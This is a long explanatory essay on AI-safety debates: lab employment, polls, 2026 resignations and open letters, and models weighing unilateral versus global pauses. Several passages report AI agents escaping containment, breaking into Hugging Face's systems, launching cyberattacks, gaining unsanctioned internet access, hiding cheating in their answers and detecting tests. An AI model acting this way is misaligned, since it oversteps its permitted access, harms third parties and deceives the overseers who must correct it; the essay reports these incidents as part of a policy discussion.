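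Bensinger's answer is that effective altruists were worse than whoever would have replaced them. That would require the replacements to have been more candid, which is doubtful. Someone who briefs European policymakers on AI wrote during the dispute that about 10% of those they meet have heard of the danger mainly from people who dismiss it, like the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun. Eminent scientists do speak candidly, but many of them think the danger is nonsense.

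Nobody has measured how much sooner the labs made AI arrive, and the published guesses vary widely. After GPT-4 came out, one LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped AI up by three to five months over the previous nine, mostly because competition had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Another thought there was only about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped AI up by more than a decade. A third had assumed that people were arguing about a speedup of ten to forty years, and was not sure that the harm of a five-year speedup would outweigh the good LessWrong had done, including explaining the alignment problem in the first place.

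*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a thought experiment on the EA Forum, removes DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from history, along with the famous people who warned about AI. Language models then reach the public in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years later than ChatGPT did. They take over office work, and nobody discusses the catastrophic risks. The date is invented, but the story illustrates a real difficulty. The same people spread the warning and helped start the labs, so a fair comparison has to remove both the warning and the labs.

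Alexander's argument that the extra years are worthless can be put as a small formula. Suppose the labs brought dangerous AI forward by *d* years, and a share *s* of the world's awakening depends on AI progress, while the rest depends on the calendar. Without the labs, the danger would come *d* years later and the awakening *s* × *d* years later, so the world would gain this much time to prepare:

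(1 − *s*) × *d*

If *s* is 1, the gain is zero and Alexander is right. If *d* is two years and *s* is one half, the world gains a year.

There are good reasons to think *s* is high. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed politicians who had ignored the subject for decades, and one LessWrong commenter had argued earlier that the public would have been frightened at about the same level of AI progress anyway, though the commenter thought racing was a separate harm that the companies could have avoided. But the person who briefs European policymakers estimated that, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, about 88% of those they meet had never had a conversation about the danger. If that is typical, then politicians' awareness depends largely on how many people explain the problem to them, which takes time whatever the models can do. Habryka also thought more people could have done this work. He estimated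 that more than 200 people worried about the risk had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from the inside, and thought they could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for Congress and explained the danger to every possible audience.

Alexander's picture of a race among careless companies leaves out Google, which invented much of the technology, and keeps OpenAI while removing the safety-minded people who helped it scale up. Without them OpenAI would presumably have been slower as well as less careful. One commenter noted that many alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and suggested that people should be suspicious when their safety research boosts the whole industry so much.

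Alexander had a stronger case about Leike, whose alignment team is real and well funded, than about Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. Alexander counted the company's $50 billion as money for alignment. Habryka thought another company trying to build superintelligence was clearly bad news, and a commenter who generally sided with Alexander said Safe Superintelligence had never published anything about how it would make progress on alignment.

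Someone who used to share Alexander's preference for trying everything raised a more basic objection. If a company delays releases only for problems it can see, researchers who solve those problems remove the reasons for delay while unrecognised problems remain. On this view, some safety work could make things worse, and it is safer to expose hidden problems or campaign for a pause. Another commenter replied that companies hold back releases for very few problems anyway, and would probably not wait for a solution to scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers) without much more evidence. In that case, solving scheming is a clear gain. The objection is therefore strongest if companies are fairly careful, which most of its likely supporters don't believe.

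### What the polls found

Habryka predicted that about 75% of people in EA's orbit who had an opinion on the quarrel would side with Alexander. Shlegeris expected that many would change their minds after reading criticism of his post. No poll tested these predictions, but several earlier polls had covered the underlying issues.

In August 2025 an EA Forum user ran *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, which drew 39 votes on what the world should do.

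| Preferred option | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US lab | 5% | 2 |

Of the 39 voters, 23 (59%) wanted a pause at some point or no AGI ever. The voters were self-selected, as the poll's author warned, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

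A second question was about what individuals may do. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* lists options including "Ok to be a capabilities employee at a safer lab for career capital/donations", similar ones for safety employees at safer and less safe labs, and, near the other end, "Not ok to use AI". The median voter thought it acceptable to work on safety at a lab.

The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, attracted only about 30 voters. They strongly opposed the idea of never building AGI and generally preferred a global pause now or soon. They thought it was fine to pay for AI and to take a safety job at a lab, even one of the less safe ones, but not to invest in AI.

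Professional researchers gave similar answers. In surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers published in 2024, about two-thirds of the researchers supported what Cameron Berg, who helped run the surveys, described as "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The researchers also tended to disagree that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, though they had expected their colleagues to agree. Supporters of a pause could therefore easily overestimate how many of their allies disapprove of lab work.

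In these small samples, at least, people commonly want a pause and also accept safety jobs at labs, as Alexander does. That doesn't answer Habryka's point about authority. In the EA Forum discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one user concluded with dismay that most of EA, or at least the people with most of its money, power and influence, wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The poll's author replied by citing the 39 votes, but conceded that they might not represent the money or the power. The poll counted each person's vote equally, regardless of wealth or influence.

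Holly Elmore of PauseAI US objected instead to EA Forum members staying friendly with people at the labs. She announced that she was leaving the forum over it and told members that they should be ashamed of their complicity. Someone pointed out that only 5% of those polled wanted to accelerate AI. Another user replied that this missed her complaint, which was mainly about people who see a double-digit chance that the labs will kill everyone and still stay friends with people there or take a salary. The second half of the poll supports her description, since most of those voters had no objection to a safety researcher taking a lab's money.

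## The resignations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. By early October, several people in similar jobs had quit and publicly explained why, and one of the world's best-known AI scientists had urged other safety-minded staff to leave too.

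### What the letter asked for

A week before the letter, OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed that escaped OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for one.

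The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was a large part of why the letter attracted so many names, since people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, Jan Leike, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever.

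A count from the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages probably understate how many agreed, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. But it takes little courage to sign something that the chief executive has signed. Some signatories' comments are more revealing. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder.

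Nate Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was still "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, though that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz also wished the sentence were stronger, but thought it had to be vague to get so many signatures.

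### Four people who left

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join the testing nonprofit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but Benton attributes this partly to luck.

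Benton would count it as a win just to hold AI progress at its present pace. This looked technically feasible to Benton, but politicians lacked the will, and companies that agreed to restrain each other could face antitrust suits. Benton doubted that politicians would find the will while outsiders couldn't see what the labs were doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton therefore wanted companies to report near-misses, disclose how fast their models were improving, and let independent assessors check their safety measures. Benton was moving to METR to do this kind of checking, which nobody can do from inside a lab.

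Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September with a long post on X. He had spent about three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He asked other lab researchers whether they wanted to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

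In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He was also disturbed that models now routinely detect when they are being tested. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He therefore gave up less than Daniel Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose in 2024, but he had no financial reason to flatter Anthropic.

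David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, which is that finding problems by releasing systems and then improving the guardrails "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argues that these failures grow as the systems get more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

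Robinson's complaint resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, but someone can accept it without believing that a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Robinson also made the complaint after writing the safety reports for twelve launches.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. Zarkesh (2026) explained the decision in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, a week after Anthropic's share listing. Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

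In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic's staff and leaders with good intentions but argues that those intentions cause the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like an altruistic duty, and any safety measure that might endanger its lead looks harmful. Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains why the company went from doubting whether it should do any capabilities research, to staying near the frontier, to pushing towards AI that improves itself. The same reasoning also gives people at Anthropic a motive to think badly of OpenAI and China, because the more they trust their competitors, the harder it is to justify racing them. Zarkesh believes Anthropic's hawkishness has already held back cooperation between labs and between countries.

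Coxon had told Axios much the same the day after he resigned, mentioning what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The claim is more credible because two people from different parts of the company noticed it. But people who have quit also have a motive to believe that quitting was right, and Zarkesh came to many of these views during three months of talking to people outside. Distrust of a rival is also not always motivated reasoning, and OpenAI's record on the Superalignment team and its exit contracts gave people at Anthropic some good reasons for it.

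In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's recent sacrifices, which include letting outside evaluators work inside the company, moving many capabilities researchers to safety, and delaying its next big training run. Zarkesh doesn't ask Anthropic to shut down, but asks its staff to trust competitors enough to agree on a common pace. As a first step, the letter cites OpenAI's decision in November to publish how well its base models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress. Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company.

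### The researchers who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's post within about a day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

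His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior people at AI developers tend to be more worried. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead. He also said researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people in the labs believe. Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, vouched for his sincerity and said he had worked on the problem for almost a decade, long before there was money in it. The replies are much weaker evidence that the 10% is right. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But none of these people has a tested method for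 estimating such probabilities.

Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon resigned, so their estimates of the risk can't explain the difference. According to Benton, safety researchers inside the labs can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Hubinger had for years counted on it being possible to make a lab stop when it had to, and he was still at Anthropic after it dropped the rule that would have required this.

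### Bengio's call

Yoshua Bengio's work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

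He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejected both the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He did not expect adequate regulation in time. Coxon had told Time that many colleagues accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio quoted this to argue that they still had a choice.

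Bengio offered an alternative employer as well as a reason to resign. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Safety researchers who leave for LawZero can continue doing technical work, which makes his advice more practical but also means he was recruiting. His advice goes well beyond that of 80,000 Hours, which still ranks some safety jobs at labs among the most useful anywhere.

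Hubinger and Marks wrote their posts a month before Bengio's essay, in response to Coxon. Benton, Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh had all resigned before the essay appeared, so it could not have prompted their decisions.

### What the resignations caused

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post in May 2024. A February 2026 warning by Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma said even that much attention surprised him.

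Coxon wasn't more senior than Leike or Sharma, and his argument was hardly new, so something else must explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg attributes it partly to timing. Americans had turned against data centres since the spring, and in one survey 64% thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views don't show whether Coxon was right. The summer's break-ins probably mattered at least as much, because readers no longer had to imagine an AI system doing something its makers had forbidden.

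Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The speed suggests that Coxon prompted these remarks, but none of them was formal action. Congress had begun to act before he resigned. On 23 July, two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as his reason.

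The incidents also explain much of what happened internationally that autumn. On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council about agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, links the scientists' October letter to similar incidents. The resignations did add to public alarm, as AFP (2026) reported in mid-September, but their effect is almost impossible to separate from that of the hacks because both were in the news at the same time.

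Several changes at the labs came too early for the resignations to have caused them. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations when they announced the summer's break-outs. By 29 July, Sam Altman had talked about the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki endorsed voluntary slowing and binding rules two days before Coxon's post. The staff letter is more likely to have influenced the companies, and Nolan thinks it was partly why they paused training. Even so, on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

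Other changes came afterwards. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported Robinson's departure alongside OpenAI's delay of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but the company had decided on the delay before his essay appeared. OpenAI also paused training in late September because, it said, a research model had gained limited internet access. Anthropic's outside evaluators resemble what Benton asked for, and its delayed training run is a step towards what Coxon wanted. Zarkesh welcomed both but did not credit them to anyone's resignation. Fear of losing more staff may well have played a part, but no lab has said so.

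The resignations' clearest effect was on other insiders. Benton had planned to write about leaving at some point, and he did so that week because of Coxon. Hubinger and Marks made their statements in answer to Coxon, and Bengio based part of his appeal on Coxon's words. Coxon gave up a job he could have kept, but as a result the public heard a senior Anthropic researcher say that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

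### Was it a campaign?

Some sceptics accepted that Coxon was sincere but found his post unhelpful. Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon had alarmed everyone without saying what anyone should do. Benton's essay, published a day later, partly addressed this complaint with specific demands for disclosure and outside checks.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, makes a more serious charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was a longtime believer in AI doom who entered the labs to change them, then timed his resignation with help from an organised network. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures,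 Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, though Goertzel concedes that the figure is "online gossip". Goertzel also cites 80,000 Hours' advice to work at labs and Coxon's plan to go into public communication about AI, but he grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

If the biographical details are right, Coxon probably arrived already worried about the danger. That would correct the popular story of a programmer who suddenly took fright at his own work, and make him a less independent witness. The details don't show that anyone planned his resignation, and Goertzel cites no message, organiser or payment connected with it. The career advice doesn't fit well with a plan either, because 80,000 Hours was calling capabilities research probably harmful in 2023, and Coxon went on to do that research.

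The timing could support either story. If Coxon had waited two months, he would have collected his shares and might have resigned around the time of Anthropic's listing, when the press would have been watching closely. But leaving before the shares vested made him more believable, and a clever campaigner might have seen that. It is harder to explain why a network that could arrange 150 million views got only about 1 million for Sharma seven months earlier. In any case, Coxon's main factual claim doesn't depend on his motives, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it while still working at Anthropic.

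The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, extended the accusation to the July letter. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. One of Guidelight's leaders has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and once worked for an effective altruist funder. Lieu had accepted donations from Anthropic. However, the letter's website disclosed the two nonprofits' support, and organisers with EA connections don't make more than a thousand employees of competing companies insincere. Wang also writes, wrongly, that the letter called on the government to slow AI down. Encode AI would also have been an awkward partner in a plan that suited Anthropic, because its strategy chief, Nathan Calvin, spent October attacking the company over its draft bill.

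## Should a safety-minded lab stop alone?

The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the means to slow down together, but Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the companies without waiting for that. On 31 October 2026, about three weeks after Bengio's appeal, Scott Alexander argued against such advice in *Against SURA*, a post that drew more than 200 comments on LessWrong. Alexander (2026) defends people who stay in the race because they hope to make its end less dangerous.

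### Three duties and two plans

Alexander breaks SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") down into three duties:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it.
- Its employees must quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its rivals.
- A country that takes the danger seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects China, say, to carry on.

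His complaint is that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause that he hopes would last decades. People would use the time to work on alignment or human intelligence, or to strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. He took the label from AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, but uses it more loosely, for any plan that aims at a global pause. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to the computers that run AI.

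Plan C is for a world without a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then, just before the rival can release a superintelligence, release one they hope is aligned. Alexander wants them to save the pause for the very end, when they could do the research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can arrange a global pause in time.

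Plan A needs public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology that can check whether countries are keeping a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies with good alignment teams, as large a lead as possible, and some assurance that they will use that lead to work on safety. A careful lab that stops today gives up its lead before the time when Alexander thinks it would be most useful. If the lab continues but its alignment researchers quit, it will have a weaker team at that time.

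An economics blogger, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives another reason to expect harm. Safety measures cost time and money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, their competitors would catch up, and he expects that companies would then take bigger risks. Decker worries less than most people in this argument, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (The start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though he promises that his views are independent.)

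Alexander writes that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more work into Plan A after ChatGPT alarmed the public, but that they have now gone too far. Newcomers, he says, either don't know that Plan C was ever a serious option or suspect that it is a trick by people who want to speed up AI.

### What stopping gains and what it costs

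Some invented numbers help show where people disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the world gets Plan A, and let *A* and *C* be the chances that humanity survives under Plan A and Plan C. If a careful lab stops alone, its example raises *p* by *x*, but its absence from the race lowers *C* by *y*.

In a share *x* of possible futures, stopping replaces Plan C with Plan A, which improves the odds by *A* − *C*. In the futures that still don't get Plan A, a share of 1 − *p* − *x*, it worsens the odds by *y*. Stopping is therefore worth it if:

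*x*(*A* − *C* + *y*) > (1 − *p*)*y*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *A* is 90%, *C* is 50% and *y* is 5 percentage points. Then *x* has to be more than 10 points, so the lab's example would have to more than double the chance of a global pause, which is a lot to expect from one company. But if alignment is so hard that *C* is only 10% and *y* is 1 point, *x* only has to be more than about 1.1 points.

Whether stopping helps can therefore depend on which view is right. If stopping raises the chance of Plan A by 5 points, the overall chance of survival falls from 54% to about 52% when *C* is 50%, but rises from 18% to about 21% when *C* is 10%.

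| Assumptions (*A* is 90% throughout) | *p* | *C* | *y* | *x* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is moderately hard | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Alignment is very hard | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 1.1 points |
| Alignment is very hard, but stopping halves Plan C's chances | 10% | 10% | 5 points | 5.3 points |
| Alignment is moderately hard, and a global pause is as likely as not | 50% | 50% | 5 points | 5.6 points |

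Pessimism about alignment makes stopping look better mostly because a pessimist thinks there is less to lose. The third row keeps *C* low but leaves *y*, the loss from stopping, at 5 points, and the threshold falls only to about half its level in the first row. The rest of the fall comes from the smaller *y*. Someone who gives Plan C a 10% chance can't lose more than 10 points by spoiling it. MIRI's position is close to the limiting case. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect extinction by default, so for them there is almost nothing to lose by stopping.

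*C* also depends on how the labs behave. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if the careful labs spend their lead on alignment, and a 20% chance if they don't. Someone who is 75% sure the labs will do this gets a *C* of 50%, while someone who is only 25% sure gets 30%. If *y* is a tenth of *C* in each case, *x* has to be more than 10 points for the trusting person and about 4 for the distrustful one, though they agree about how hard alignment is. Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead, which resembles Plan C, but the company dropped its stricter promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

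Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the sign of *y*. In his reply, he accepts that full obedience to all three duties would hurt Plan C, but he thinks moderate versions probably help both plans, though by different amounts. For example, a frightened public makes a treaty more likely and might also press a leading lab to spend its lead on safety. If *y* is zero or negative, stopping is worth it for any positive *x*.

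According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also disputes the sign of *x*, because he thinks SURA would make even Plan A less likely. This could happen, for example, if a lab that dropped out lost the influence over governments that comes with being a leader. In that case, stopping would be a mistake no matter how hard alignment is, unless it somehow improved Plan C.

Mowshowitz and Alexander agree about more than their titles suggest. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Plan C accounts for five-sixths of those futures in the first row of the table and still accounts for half in the second. Mowshowitz also agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but he doesn't think this means each person or group should, since some can campaign for a treaty while others prepare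 for its failure.

For a single employee, *x* and *y* are tiny, so only their ratio matters. With a *C* of 50%, quitting is worth it if it raises Plan A's chances by more than 2.25 times as much as it lowers Plan C's. With a *C* of 10%, the ratio has to be more than about 1.1. The difficulty of alignment therefore matters much less to an employee's decision than to a company's. A bigger factor is whether the person would do more good inside the lab, perhaps as an excellent alignment researcher, or outside it, where an unknown engineer's resignation may go unnoticed.

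### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause to attack, and points out that Alexander admits this late in his post. Irving prefers a conditional pause, which ends if nobody follows. The lab could stop only its largest training runs, or also stop smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. Irving would then have the lab work with others to strengthen its definition of a pause and gradually make it compatible with what other companies and countries were doing.

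This makes *y* smaller. Suppose a pause with an exit takes 1 point from Plan C instead of 5. If alignment is moderately hard, *x* then has to be about 2.2 points instead of 10.

How much a lab loses by pausing depends on its lead. Suppose a lab six months ahead pauses for two months, sees that nobody has followed, and resumes with a lead of four. It has lost a third of its lead, but its researchers have had two months to work on alignment. Alexander argues for waiting because the same people would learn more with better models, so suppose a month of research at the end is worth three months now. The research done during the pause then makes up for about 0.7 of the two late months lost, leaving a net loss of about 1.3 months out of six. If the lab's lead is less than a month, as CA23 expects in Anthropic's case, the pause would use up all of it, but Plan C had little to offer such a lab anyway.

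If a company pauses but may resume, rivals who expect it to resume can wait, so the pause may do less than a permanent stop to bring about a treaty. The company also has to judge whether its rivals have paused too, and a competitor might promise to pause but secretly continue. Irving argues against Alexander that, because of this difficulty, getting companies to promise "we will stop if you do" is not clearly easier than getting one of them to stop.

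Irving doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger. In a conference debate in August 2026, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond present human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving has worked at several labs and at the British government's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. His position shows that people can think alignment fairly tractable and still support a pause by one lab, provided they think the pause would have few downsides.

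A country could do the same. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland is one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, the group whose plans Alexander adapted. The main difference between his proposal and the third of the duties Alexander rejects is that the United States could resume research if talks failed.

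Lifland also doubts that a lead could ever be long enough, because he thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He was replying to Dario Amodei, who had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

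This is awkward for Alexander's defence of the careful labs. He supports them as a fallback for people who would prefer a global pause, but the head of the lab that best fits his description doesn't want a pause.

### Racing under another name

Vitalik Buterin compared Alexander's plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who wanted the United States to get ahead and dominate. He found Alexander's tone wise and the entrepreneur's jingoistic, but thought both writers were recommending the same behaviour, in which people who consider themselves the good side build powerful AI quickly so that the bad side won't have it first.

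Buterin, who has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, uses one of Alexander's essays against him. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Debate is asymmetric because the truth is easier to support with good evidence, while violence is symmetric because a bad person's punch hits as hard as a good person's. Alexander wanted people to prefer debate even when they felt sure of their cause.

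Buterin sees Plan C as the opposite of this, since any company convinced of its own virtue can follow it. He asks what happens if, in most conflicts, each side has good reason to think it is right. If three labs each believe they are the careful one, all three will race to widen their lead, and none will gain much. Simeon Campos made a similar complaint in 2023 about scaling policies that let a lab race ahead because it thinks itself responsible. Buterin believes AI circles in the Bay Area used to think about what a large coalition could accept and now think about what their own small one should do.

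In the answer Ben Pace quotes, Alexander says he doesn't see why people who try hard for a mutual pause and fail should then press the better side to surrender. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves.

Buterin's comparison is fair for most of the plan's duration. Alexander does want the careful labs as far ahead as possible, and a lab that plans to use its lead to stop in the final months looks exactly the same beforehand as one that intends to keep going. Its rivals can't tell the difference, so they have a strong reason to speed up, which shrinks the lead that Plan C depends on. The plans differ greatly at the end, when a careful lab stops and a domineering one doesn't, but outsiders have to trust that the careful lab will stop.

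Plan C would also be hard for the company to carry out at that point. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) divides safe development into three abilities: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. A lab following Plan C needs all three within a few months. It must recognise that its model is close to the dangerous level, stop a project it has spent billions on, and then work out how to align the next system before a competitor catches up. Labs that had practised stopping earlier, when less was at stake, might find this easier, which is an argument for Irving's kind of pause even on Alexander's terms.

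### Taking part in a grave wrong

Some critics think calculating the odds isn't enough to settle the question, because it may be wrong to help build something that could kill everyone, even if a careful person's participation makes the outcome slightly better.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who badly needs work and could get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian, who judges acts purely by their results, would tell George to take it. Williams thought this left out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

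A safety-minded engineer at an AI lab is in much the same position, except that the possible harm is far greater. This makes taking part worse, but it also makes a strict refusal harder to defend if taking part would improve humanity's chances.

Alexander uses examples to argue that people accept this kind of compromise all the time. He thinks both of America's main parties lie constantly, yet he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He considers war evil but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army, or arms makers to stop supplying it. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't want any country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because he doesn't want to leave public debate to bad people. He concedes that none of these is a perfect analogy, but he finds them more useful than asking, ever more loudly, why people who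 oppose the doom machine are building it.

Pace offered different analogies. In one, Mexican drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the government. A group of citizens builds its own army to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another analogy, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they intend to make safe once everyone has joined.

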